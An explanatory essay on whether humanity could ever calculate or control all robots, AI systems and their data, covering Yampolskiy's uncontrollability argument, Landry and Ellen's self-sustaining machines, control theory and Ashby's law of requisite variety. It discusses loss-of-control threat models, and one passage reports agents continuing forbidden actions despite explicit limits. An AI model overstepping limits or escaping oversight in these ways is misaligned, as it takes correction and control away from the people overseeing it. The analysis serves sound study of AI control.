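# Whether Humanity Could Ever Calculate or Control All Robots, AI Systems and Their Data

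## The claim and its premises

Some writers on technology hold that humans could never calculate or control all the world's robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the data they use. Their broadest reason is that these machines interact with people, markets, crops, weather and one another, and no mind or machine could model all of that. On this view, better engineering and stricter laws would help only a little, because the difficulty is inherent in the task.

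An AI model is a very large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running the formula on examples, often much of the text on the internet, and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Because nobody writes the numbers by hand, nobody can tell what the model will do simply by reading them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can copy and run it. An AI agent is an AI system that acts by itself to complete a task, for example by running software or using websites, and one model can run thousands of agents at once.

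A robot has a body. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, follows the International Organization for Standardization, which defines an industrial robot as an automatic manipulator, typically an arm. It moves along three or more axes, and its owner can reprogram it for different jobs. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. Many robots, such as welding arms that repeat one movement all day, contain no AI.

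### Who makes the claim

The most categorical statement comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a Daily Philosophy essay that condenses a longer 2020 paper, he writes that AI and its more advanced version, superintelligence (AI that far outdoes people at nearly every mental task), "could never be fully controlled". He argues that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. He also writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into it, but nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved.

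The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has developed Landry's argument for readers in AI safety, start from a different kind of machine, one that learns and that maintains and reproduces its own parts without human help. They argue that no method of control could contain the effects of such a machine on the rest of the world over the long run. Ellen concludes that nobody should even come close to building one.

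Carl Pabo, a biophysicist, makes a broader but weaker claim about technological civilisation as a whole. In Project Syndicate's *Escaping the Global Complexity Trap*, he writes that growing complexity is creating "a world that no one understands in detail", contrary to the long-standing assumption that knowledge, and with it human control of our fate, would keep increasing. Billions of devices, protocols, ideas, traditions and people interact every second, and Pabo calls the resulting challenge "possibly unmanageable", which allows for a solution that Yampolskiy rules out.

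In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) describes networks that steer large parts of life with nobody in control. Suppose a company wants a live map of road traffic. It gives drivers the map, and in return their cars report their location and speed. Drivers who see a jam turn off, which changes the map, and other drivers respond to the change. Before long the map is directing the traffic it was made to record. "Nowhere is there any controlling model of the system except the system itself," Dyson writes. He says that Sabre, the airline booking system that grew out of an American air-defence network of the 1950s, similarly began as a map of available seats and came to control where and when airliners would fly. He also describes a student social network that starts as a model of who knows whom and becomes the thing it modelled.

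Dyson's worry differs from Yampolskiy's more than their shared vocabulary suggests. In Dyson's example, the traffic is under control, but no person controls it. He thinks such systems are spreading because they work statistically on whole streams of signals, much as a nervous system does. He also holds that people stay in control of computers only as long as computers need human programmers.

### What the claim runs together

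These writers do not all make the same claim, and the short form of the claim does not separate several questions that can have different answers.

Calculating a system means working out in advance, from some description of it, what it will do. Controlling it means acting on it so that it does what one wants. In familiar cases, either is possible without the other. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead but cannot delay them, and a rider can steer a horse without calculating how its muscles will move. Anyone who shows that AI systems cannot be calculated therefore still needs a separate argument that they cannot be controlled.

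The word "all" matters just as much. One forgotten robot vacuum cleaner would make the sentence "humanity controls all robots" false, though nobody would worry about it. Most people presumably want control to prevent any machine, or combination of machines, from doing grave harm. Controlling the dangerous systems, or the chips and factories they depend on, might be enough for that. It might not be enough if many small systems that nobody watches add up to something large, as they do in Dyson's traffic.

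Something can be impossible in principle or only in practice. It is impossible in principle when no method could achieve it, however much time, money and ingenuity people had, because it contradicts logic or a law of nature. Naming the largest prime number and building a perpetual motion machine are both impossible in this sense. Something is impossible in practice when a method exists, or might exist, but costs too much, takes too long or needs knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but it would need vastly more time than the universe has existed. Things that are impossible in practice can later become possible. Nobody could fly an aeroplane across an ocean in 1850, but a century later airlines were carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

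Only a proof or a very well-tested law can show that something is impossible in principle, and only for the exact thing it covers. A claim about practice rests on cases, costs and trends. Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen argue about principle. Pabo's warning reads more naturally as a claim about practice, though he does not make this distinction himself.

The writers also have different machines in mind, which affects how far their arguments apply. Pabo and Dyson write about networks that already exist. Yampolskiy writes mainly about superintelligence, and Landry and Ellen about machinery that needs no people to keep it going, which nobody has built. An argument about an AI that outwits its overseers (the people, institutions or machines that check what it does and can correct or stop it) has little bearing on warehouse robots, and a good safety record with those robots is weak evidence that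 a superintelligence would be safe.

### A rough census

Nobody has an exact count of the robots, AI systems and data to be controlled, and existing counts measure different things. Factory robots are the easiest to count. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year before and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

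For service robots, the federation reports sales rather than the number in use. Its release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), puts sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Consumers bought 34.2 million robots that year, nearly seven times the number at work in all the world's factories. Only about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold, and people often still have to operate them remotely. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are presumably higher.

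Robots are far outnumbered by other connected machines, such as meters, cameras, cars and pumps. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025. That is 13% more than a year earlier, and between two and three for every person alive. Businesses and other organisations account for 45% of the connections. Most of these devices are not AI systems in any meaningful sense, but they can send data to AI systems and carry out instructions from them.

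The number of AI models depends on what counts as a separate model. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, reported more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets on its site in 2025. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* uses a broader category, citing the Stanford AI Index for over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, up from a million in 2020. Many of these entries are adaptations of others. Lambert and Brand (2026) identify about 1,500 mainline models, from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, as the foundation of the open ecosystem. That is roughly one for every 1,300 public models on Hugging Face. None of these figures include the models that companies keep to themselves, including those behind the best-known assistants. Each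 of those can answer a great many users at once, so the number of models is a poor guide to how much they do.

Agents are the hardest to count, because a program can start one, copy it a thousand times and shut down every copy within the hour. Most estimates come from forecasters. IDC (2025), a market research company, projected more than a billion active agents worldwide by 2029, forty times the number in 2025. TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (2026), a Chinese news brief, gives IDC's later figures as 28.6 million active agents in 2025, an expected 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.2 billion in 2030. These figures are for agents that do real work on a given day, a measure proposed by Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese company Baidu. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) puts the number of active agents in China at 4.95 million in 2026.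 That is about 6% of IDC's worldwide figure for the year, which seems far too low, so the two counts probably use different definitions.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the hardware supply could support. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, to work out how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They estimate that the computing power produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could hold back this capacity, and the estimate doesn't show whether there would be work for so many agents.

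### The argument in seven premises

No single author sets out the whole argument. Its seven premises come from several writers, some of whom would reject at least one premise.

1. To control AI systems and robots is to have control of every part: to steer each component of the whole at all times. Writers seldom put it so baldly, but "all" and "fully" point that way, and it is the strictest reading of "control".

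2. A controller must be as complex as what it controls. Dyson takes this from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), and lists it as the first law of artificial intelligence. If human minds and institutions are simpler than all AI systems together with the world these act in, they fall short.

3. No mind or machine can calculate life on Earth, and nobody can control what nobody can calculate. For the first half Dyson offers a thought of the mathematician John von Neumann, that a complex system is its own simplest description. The simplest complete model of an organism would be the organism, and anything smaller leaves something out.

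4. No procedure can tell in advance whether a program is safe. Yampolskiy draws on paradoxes of self-reference to argue that safe control is impossible. Dyson reaches a similar place by another road: people can build a thing that works without understanding how it works, and so, he thinks, they will have to take the good conduct of a true AI on faith.

5. Nobody can observe all the systems and all their data. The devices run to billions, anyone can copy an open-weight model, and an agent may exist for only a few minutes.

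6. Delegation does not help. Institutions are made of people and share their limits. If people hand the work of oversight to machines, someone has to control those machines, and Yampolskiy holds that a person who leaves the decisions to an AI, even a friendly one, has given up control.

7. What escapes control grows. Landry and Ellen supply the mechanism with substrate-needs convergence, the theory that self-sufficient machines would drift toward making the Earth fit for machines and unfit for life.

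The standard is control of every part, and according to the premises about complexity and calculation, no controller could know enough to meet it. Premises 4, 5 and 6 are meant to rule out the obvious ways around this, which are testing each program before it runs, watching it while it runs, and getting help with the watching. Without premise 7, the argument would prove only that humanity's control of its machines is incomplete, and people already live with incomplete control of rivers and road traffic. The claim about growth in premise 7 is needed to conclude that incomplete control leads to catastrophe.

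Ellen's argument does not depend on premise 1. He grants that every method of control is incomplete, and asks whether people can achieve more control than safety requires. A reader can therefore reject the strict definition of control and still reach a version of the conclusion, if even the lesser amount that safety requires is unachievable.

Premises 2 and 4 and the first half of premise 3 are claims about principle, so mathematics can test them once someone states them exactly. The claim that nobody can observe everything is mostly about practice, so a new register or sensor could directly affect how well it holds. The premises about delegation and growth combine logic with guesses about how institutions and machines will behave, so a theorem alone won't settle them.

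## What it means to control something

In the ordinary sense of the word, control does not require certainty. If a woman puts a chair by the window, locks the room and goes away for a week, most people would say that she controls where the chair stands, even though a plumber may have a key or the floor may give way. If control required certainty, nobody would control anything. Humanity would then be unable to control all AI systems, but for a reason that applies equally to furniture.

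Premise 1 uses a different strict standard, control of every part. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that counts against this standard. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock where he wants it, though he does not directly control each sheep at all times. By the standard of premise 1, he has no control of the flock. But he does control outcomes, which means keeping chosen results within chosen bounds, whatever the individual parts do. Premise 1 matters only if people need more than control of outcomes from AI, and researchers' definitions suggest that people mostly do not.

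### Steering towards chosen states

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines system A as controlling system B if A can influence B to bring about one of the states A desires, where a state is a condition of the universe. For example, a shepherd's desired states are all those in which the sheep are in the pen, wherever each one stands. A's desired states could be narrow enough to fix every part of B, but the definition doesn't require that.

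Yampolskiy also distinguishes four kinds of control by how a machine handles what people want. In his example, a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car takes the order literally and brakes in its lane. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it works out why the passenger wants to stop, perhaps to use a toilet, and drives to the next service station. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the passenger in the long run. With each step, the passenger may be better off but has less say in what happens. Yampolskiy's general verdict that AI is uncontrollable covers all these different kinds of control. His survey with Brcic is more guarded than his essays. It lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved, though not rigorously, and only "under degenerate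 conditions", which in mathematics means special, extreme cases.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, defines these ideas exactly. A system is state controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is output controllable if inputs can do the same for its outputs, the results somebody cares about. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, people who speak of control usually mean controlling outputs.

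A house with two temperatures is enough to show the difference. Upstairs there is a heat pump, which can warm or cool the rooms, and in the cellar there is nothing. Let x be the number of degrees by which upstairs is too warm, y the same for the cellar, and u the number of degrees the pump adds in an hour (negative when it cools). Every hour, half of the cellar's excess warmth moves upstairs:

x(next hour) = x + ½y + u

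y(next hour) = ½y

The pump's setting, u, appears only in the first line. If x starts at 4 and y at 8, the owner can set u to −8, and upstairs reaches the right temperature within the hour. Settings of −2 and then −1 keep it there, while the cellar goes from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 whatever she does. She cannot hold the cellar at 8, so the house is not state controllable, but its upstairs temperature is output controllable. Control theorists have a general test for state controllability. One unit of pumping moves the pair (x, y) by (1, 0), and an hour later the effect of that unit is still (1, 0). Both effects point the same way, so the pump can move the house only along a line in the plane of possible states.

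Suppose instead that something is smouldering in the cellar, and its excess warmth doubles every hour instead of halving, from 8 to 16 to 32. The owner has to cool harder each hour until the pump reaches its limit. She had no control of the cellar in either case, but this did no harm until the excess warmth grew instead of fading by itself, and then it ruined everything. If premise 7 is right, AI resembles the smouldering cellar.

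A related property is observability. A system is observable if somebody can work out its state from its inputs and outputs. Our owner can work out the cellar temperature, y, without a thermometer there, because y is twice the difference between the change upstairs and the pump's setting. She can therefore know a temperature exactly without being able to alter it. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that state control is impossible without observability, but control theory doesn't go that far. It links the controllability of one system to the observability of its mirror image, a second system with inputs and outputs swapped. If the cellar had its own heat pump, thick insulation and no thermometer, suitable settings could take the house to any state, though nobody could tell which state it was in. In practice, people who steer something usually do need to see it.

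Seeing something may not be enough to control it, however. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for programmers who run several coding agents at once. The tool made them better at noticing when an agent needed help, but their sense of control rose only from 3.94 to 4.31, and their rating of how well their interventions worked rose only from 3.94 to 4.13. Neither change was statistically significant. Some said the tool had taken over the bookkeeping that used to make them feel in control. The comparison involved only 16 people, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

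### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues start from what people want to do, then ask what they need to steer. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise. A lottery winner didn't control winning either, because they couldn't do it reliably. In their terms, an entity sets a goal and a system achieves it. When a thermostat holds an office within two degrees of 20°C, the person who chose that temperature is in control, and the thermostat is part of how they achieve the goal.

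They list four things that an entity needs to control something. The first is the ability to set goals and to drop or replace them. When snow closes a road, a delivery company has to find another route or give up on delivering its parcels that day. If it could only keep sending trucks to the closed road, it would no longer be in control.

It also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. For the office, that means a thermometer, a heater, and a rule for when to switch the heater on.

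To control something, a system also needs enough variety. Chin and colleagues take this term from Ashby's law and use it broadly to mean the capacity to deal with disturbances. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a strong one whose thermometer takes a reading once a year. They separate what a system can do from what it will do, since a powerful heater is no help if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Their business example is Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Service then got much worse in unusual cases because the assistant had too few ways of responding, and the company went back to hiring people.

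The last requirement is that the goals of the parts agree well enough with the goal of the whole. A delivery company gives its drivers routes and schedules, and perhaps a bonus for parcels delivered, but leaves the driving to them. A driver can also want to learn the guitar, provided that he practises after work, because goals only need to agree where they affect each other. Tighter rules keep drivers closer to what the company wants, but leave them fewer ways to cope with surprises.

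Chin and colleagues therefore hold that nobody ever has absolute control. No goal is certain to be reached, no control loop is sure to work faultlessly, no system can handle every possible disturbance, and anyone who relies on others gives them some of the power. They conclude that being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component at all times. This amounts to rejecting premise 1 for the cases of drivers and sheep as well as for AI.

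Their definition also ties control to a goal. An entity can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other. The claim that humanity cannot control AI is therefore incomplete until somebody names a goal. If the goal is that no chatbot ever gives bad advice, the claim is plainly true. If the goal is that no AI system brings down a national power grid, the claim may be true or false, and evidence could help decide which.

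The word "reliably" is the weak point, because its meaning depends on whoever sets the goal. Equipment that works 95% of the time may be good enough for an office. But even a 99% chance each year of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe is poor. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Controlling outcomes requires much less than controlling every part, but it can still require more than anyone can achieve.

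The definition is also too easy to satisfy, because people can keep control by wanting less. A prisoner who has learned to want only what his cell contains would count as being in control, because he sets attainable goals and reaches them all. Chin and colleagues partly address this problem, since they count giving up goals, or replacing productive goals with unproductive ones, as losing control. But applying this rule requires judging which goals were worth keeping.

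### Who controls on humanity's behalf

A company has a board, but Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority, no stated objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people and many institutions argue, trade and imitate one another. Chin and colleagues still think humanity can act as a controller, though slowly, and they cite the United Nations' development goals and the worldwide ban on the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer.

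They argue that humanity is more likely to lose control gradually than in one event, as people and organisations hand decisions to AI, often for good local reasons. Part of the danger is that mistakes once scattered among many human decision-makers may become the shared mistakes of a few models. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for businesses that build on language models. AI can also affect what people want. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed changed users' political attitudes, and the change lasted after they returned to a chronological feed. Because choosing goals is half of the definition of control, humanity could lose some control this way even if every off switch still worked.

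Humanity may not have goals at all. Chin and colleagues infer goals from what humanity does, and admit that this is rather subjective. Almost any result could then pass for something humanity wanted, which would make a loss of control hard to recognise. The idea that humanity has goals works better for those that people have written into treaties, or that nearly everyone shares, such as survival.

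Some theorists deny that anybody controls a society. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system, never command it. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related view, that designers can control technology on a small scale but that cause and effect become too tangled for control on a large scale. If that were right, AI would always have been out of control, for the same reason as parliaments and stock markets. Watson and Brezovec allow that people can watch how a system works and shape the conditions it operates in. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control, and the reply seems fair. A government that cannot command its citizens to drive safely can still build roundabouts and see whether fewer people die.

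Milton Mueller, who writes for the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, distinguishes three kinds of control. First-order control belongs to an individual person, animal or machine that keeps itself on course, like a human who eats when hungry or a missile that homes in on its assigned target. Second-order control is spread across many interdependent actors and works through things like prices, laws and languages, which people made but no single person directs. Dyson's traffic map would be an example. Mueller thinks second-order control has existed for centuries and that AI is only its latest form. Third-order control is public policy, in which people act together to change the results of the other two, slowly and with imperfect knowledge.

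He tells people who fear a machine takeover that "humans, not AI, are the ones who decide what tasks AI performs." He argues that machines have no values or purposes of their own and that they have an on-off switch. He makes an exception for a machine that could preserve and reproduce itself without people, the kind that worries Landry and Ellen, but he sees no sign that AI development is leading to one.

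This answer fits the agents of 2026 less well. A person still gives an agent its task, but the agent breaks the task into steps and chooses how to carry them out, so it sets most of the sub-goals itself. An off switch also helps only if the agent yields to it, and Li, Feng and Sun (2026) found in *Position* that agents with current safeguards often continued with forbidden actions despite explicit limits.

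Even a simple tool under close human supervision can produce something that nobody wanted. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks in South Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues summarise the company's investigation and press reports. Staff had allegedly asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. Customers organised a boycott and the chief executive lost his job.

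Mueller would say that the humans were at fault, and he would be right, because they chose the task and could have stopped the result. But the company had still lost control of the outcome, even though humans were responsible for it. Mueller makes a stronger point about third-order control, arguing that people have kept the dangers of nuclear weapons in check through treaties and political institutions without steering every part of the system.

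### Letting go in order to keep control

People often use a machine to gain more control over a task, then worry that it is taking control away from them. Di Nucci (2020) named this pattern in *The Control Paradox*. According to a summary in The Living Library, he also finds it in politics, where citizens hand power to representatives for the sake of better government and then feel powerless.

Chin and colleagues use the paradox to argue that an organisation may have to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. A manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers, for example, is likely to get worse research. However, *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how handing routine work to an AI frees people for harder tasks but reduces their oversight, and recommends that they check at least a sample of the output.

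People can also want too much control over AI. According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Nyholm holds that control over oneself is usually good but control over others is not, with slavery as the extreme case, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. Another philosopher, Vacek, answered that limited but considerable control is desirable. Nyholm's concern doesn't apply to a welding arm, but it might apply to a robot built to resemble a person. His doubt is about whether people should have complete control, which is a separate question from whether they can.

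The most detailed account of control at a distance comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over such weapons but had no detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

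Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so it would have acted differently if these had been different. A program that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed this test, though its answers were good. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

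Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Then nobody meets both conditions, and the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone meant well.

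Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under control when the people responsible for it are far away and made their decisions long before. They also hold that a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is not in control, however close they are to the machine. Sometimes the easier way to keep a system under control is to change its surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may stay under control if it has its own lane. People can still do wrong with a system that is under control. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because both conditions are met.

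In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply these conditions to an agent that handles mail for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines requests, dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would be doing the work herself, and if she only checked overall patterns now and then, she would discover a breach of confidence too late. They propose that she write down beforehand what the agent may do, which values it should respect and when it must stop and ask her, then read the records afterwards and revise her instructions. They warn that an agent may perfectly follow narrow instructions to send a draft or book a meeting and still miss the wider purposes behind them, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. A human assistant picks up many of those purposes from colleagues and conversation, but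 an agent may need them spelled out.

Her arrangement could work well for one agent whose owner makes the effort. But the claim that humanity cannot have meaningful human control of every AI system is true if even one copy of an open-weight model has an operator who misjudges what it can do and builders who no longer feel responsible for it. That copy, like the forgotten vacuum cleaner, may never hurt anyone, and these definitions do not settle whether people can control the dangerous systems.

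## Whether a controller must be as complex as what it controls

Premise 2 is that a controller must be as complex as what it controls. It goes back to the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby derived in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and which Chin and colleagues made one of their four requirements for control. Ashby's law has a short proof, but it is weaker than the premise.

### Ashby's table

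Ashby imagines a game between two players, D and R, who can both see a table. D moves first and picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. R sees which row it is and picks a column, which stands for a response. The letter where they meet is the outcome. In this small version, D has four moves and R has two:

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
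| 4 | d | c |

No letter occurs twice in a column, so if R always makes the same response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. Suppose the target is *a*. R can produce it by answering disturbance 1 with response 1 and disturbance 2 with response 2, but the other two rows contain no *a*. At best, R can limit the outcomes to two, for example *a* and *c*.

Rearranging the letters would not help. As long as no letter repeats within a column, each letter can cover at most two rows in a table with two columns. With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, each outcome can cover at most 8 rows, so R is left with at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 different outcomes.

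Variety is the number of distinguishable states, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which gives the variety in bits. It takes six yes-or-no questions to single out one of 64 disturbances, so their variety is 6 bits, and the variety of 8 responses is 3 bits. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here that is 6 − 3 = 3 bits, or eight outcomes. To hold the outcome at a single value (0 bits of variety), R needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that all differ in brightness or distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings for every picture to come out equally well.

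Ashby pointed out that no new device or discovery can overturn the law, because it is about how letters can be arranged in a table. By this measure, he concluded, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", although people commonly called it total. He left this conclusion to be tested in the future. If he was right, an AI safety office with 200 staff could exert 200 man-powers of control, even if it was responsible for many millions of agents.

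### What the law takes for granted

The proof assumes that no outcome occurs twice in a column, which in practice means that every disturbance would change the result if the controller did nothing. Many real disturbances would not change it. Rain, hail and falling twigs are different events, but a sound roof keeps the carpet dry in all three. Ashby's example is a tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing without the tortoise having to respond.

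He extends the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can occur up to *k* times in a column, the bound drops by the logarithm of *k*:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − log₂ *k*

With 64 disturbances, 8 responses and *k* = 8, the right-hand side is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0, so eight responses may be enough to hold the outcome perfectly steady, provided the letters are in the right places. For this reason Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, reject the popular version of the law (Premise 2), in which the controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Their example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet usually manages to find food and avoid poison in a complicated environment. Usually succeeding is good enough for bacteria because they exist in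 huge numbers, but it would be less reassuring for a civilisation that has only one chance.

The law also limits only the number of different outcomes, and people seldom require exactly one. If all eight remaining outcomes are acceptable, the controller with 3 bits of variety is sufficient.

The law also doesn't depend on the size of the system. Ashby writes that large systems are usually hard to regulate mainly because of the variety of the disturbances, not because of size itself. That variety tends to grow with size but need not. In one of his exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, any of which may be present in any given second, and has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second. The nerve can therefore carry 2,000 bits a second, far more than the 10 needed to identify which dangers are present. The forest around the insect has vastly more states than these dangers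 account for, but nearly all of them make no difference to whether the insect survives.

The assumption that R detects the disturbance before responding makes control look easier than it is. A thermostat, by contrast, reacts to an open window only after the room has begun to cool. Ashby shows that a regulator of this kind can never be perfect, because its only source of information is the error it is supposed to remove. A slightly cold room does no harm, but if the error is an irreversible catastrophe, the controller has to respond to earlier signs. Having enough variety also doesn't guarantee that the controller will pick the right response, or pick it in time.

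These conditions tie premise 2 to premise 1. If the goal is to control every part, the outcome includes the state of every component, so any disturbance that affects a component changes the outcome. *k* is then 1, and the law applies in full. People who want to keep only a few outcomes within bounds can benefit from roofs and shells, and may need far less variety than the world contains. The law still limits them if many dangers that each need a different response get through. An AI system that deliberately looks for disturbances that people's existing responses do not cover could produce dangers of that kind.

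### What a controller has to find out

Ashby counted responses. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, count the information that a controller gathers. They measure disorder as entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it takes, on average, to find out which state a system is in. If each state *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

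This comes to 1 bit for a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and 6 bits for 64 equally likely states.

An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system. A closed-loop controller looks first and lets what it finds decide the action. Touchette and Lloyd prove that

disorder removed by looking ≤ most disorder removable without looking + information gathered

Each bit of information therefore removes at most one extra bit of disorder. In their example, a controller can leave a switch alone or flip it. If it flips the switch without checking it, the switch is as likely to be on as before. If it checks first, it gathers one bit and flips the switch only when it is on, so the switch always ends up off. Turning off six such switches this way would require six bits.

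If the controller has a button that turns the switch off whatever its position, it needs no information. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd call such actions many-to-one, because they take many starting states to fewer end states. Cutting the power to a computer is also many-to-one, so someone who pulls the plug doesn't need to know what state the machine was in. This is a large exception to the idea that people must understand an AI system in detail before they can control it. But pulling the plug doesn't stop copies running elsewhere or undo harm already done, and it also stops the system's useful work.

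Under this bound, if every available action makes the system more disorderly, as can happen in chaotic systems, the controller has to keep gathering information just to stop the disorder from growing. Touchette and Lloyd also note that control takes more than low entropy. A switch that is permanently stuck on has no entropy, but it is in the wrong state for someone who wants it off.

### Whether a good controller needs a model

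*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to revive premise 2. If every good controller had to contain a model of what it controls, and only something as complex as the living world could model the living world, then no simpler controller could control it well.

Their theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only regulators that keep the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible and are no more complicated than necessary. According to the restatement in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), such a regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system. This means that each state of the system corresponds to exactly one state of the regulator, though many system states can share the same one. A thermostat with two settings can meet this condition, with every temperature below 20°C corresponding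 to "on" and every other temperature to "off".

The good regulator theorem shows, roughly, that the best and simplest regulator always does the same thing in the same situation. A regulator that varied its response to the same situation would be either less successful or needlessly complicated. Where a single response suits every situation, the "model" has only one state and carries no information about the system. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, remarks in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has ever seen on a mathematics paper. People usually take a model to be something from which they could reconstruct the system's variables, and a regulator can satisfy the theorem without containing one.

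Wentworth then repairs the theorem by adding an information bottleneck. The regulator must compress its observations into a limited memory before it learns which task it will face. To do as well as possible on whichever task comes up, it has to store a model of the system. This comes closer to supporting premise 2, since people who oversee AI cannot know in advance which problem they will face. But the regulator only has to store what its observations reveal about the system, which can be far less than the system contains. Another extension, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, covers cases where chance affects the outcome.

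The original theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, which no animal or robot has. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. It proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, even if it sees only part of its surroundings, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its senses supply new information. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* points out that this model is part of the observer's interpretation and need not be represented inside the agent. The theorem doesn't require the beliefs to be as detailed as the environment itself, so it offers little support for premise 2.

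### From variety to complexity

Premise 2 is about complexity, while Ashby's law is about variety. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), the complexity scientist Carlos Gershenson tries to connect them. He credits the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam with observing that variety can be a synonym for complexity, a word that did not yet have its current meaning when Ashby wrote. The resulting law of requisite complexity, that an efficient active controller must be at least as complex as what it controls, is almost exactly premise 2.

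Gershenson illustrates the step from variety to complexity with a factory robot. If the robot has to fit four types of screw, it must tell four situations apart and act correctly in each. If the factory adds two more types, it needs six responses. But this is an example of Ashby's original law, which is about variety, and it doesn't show that the law also holds for complexity.

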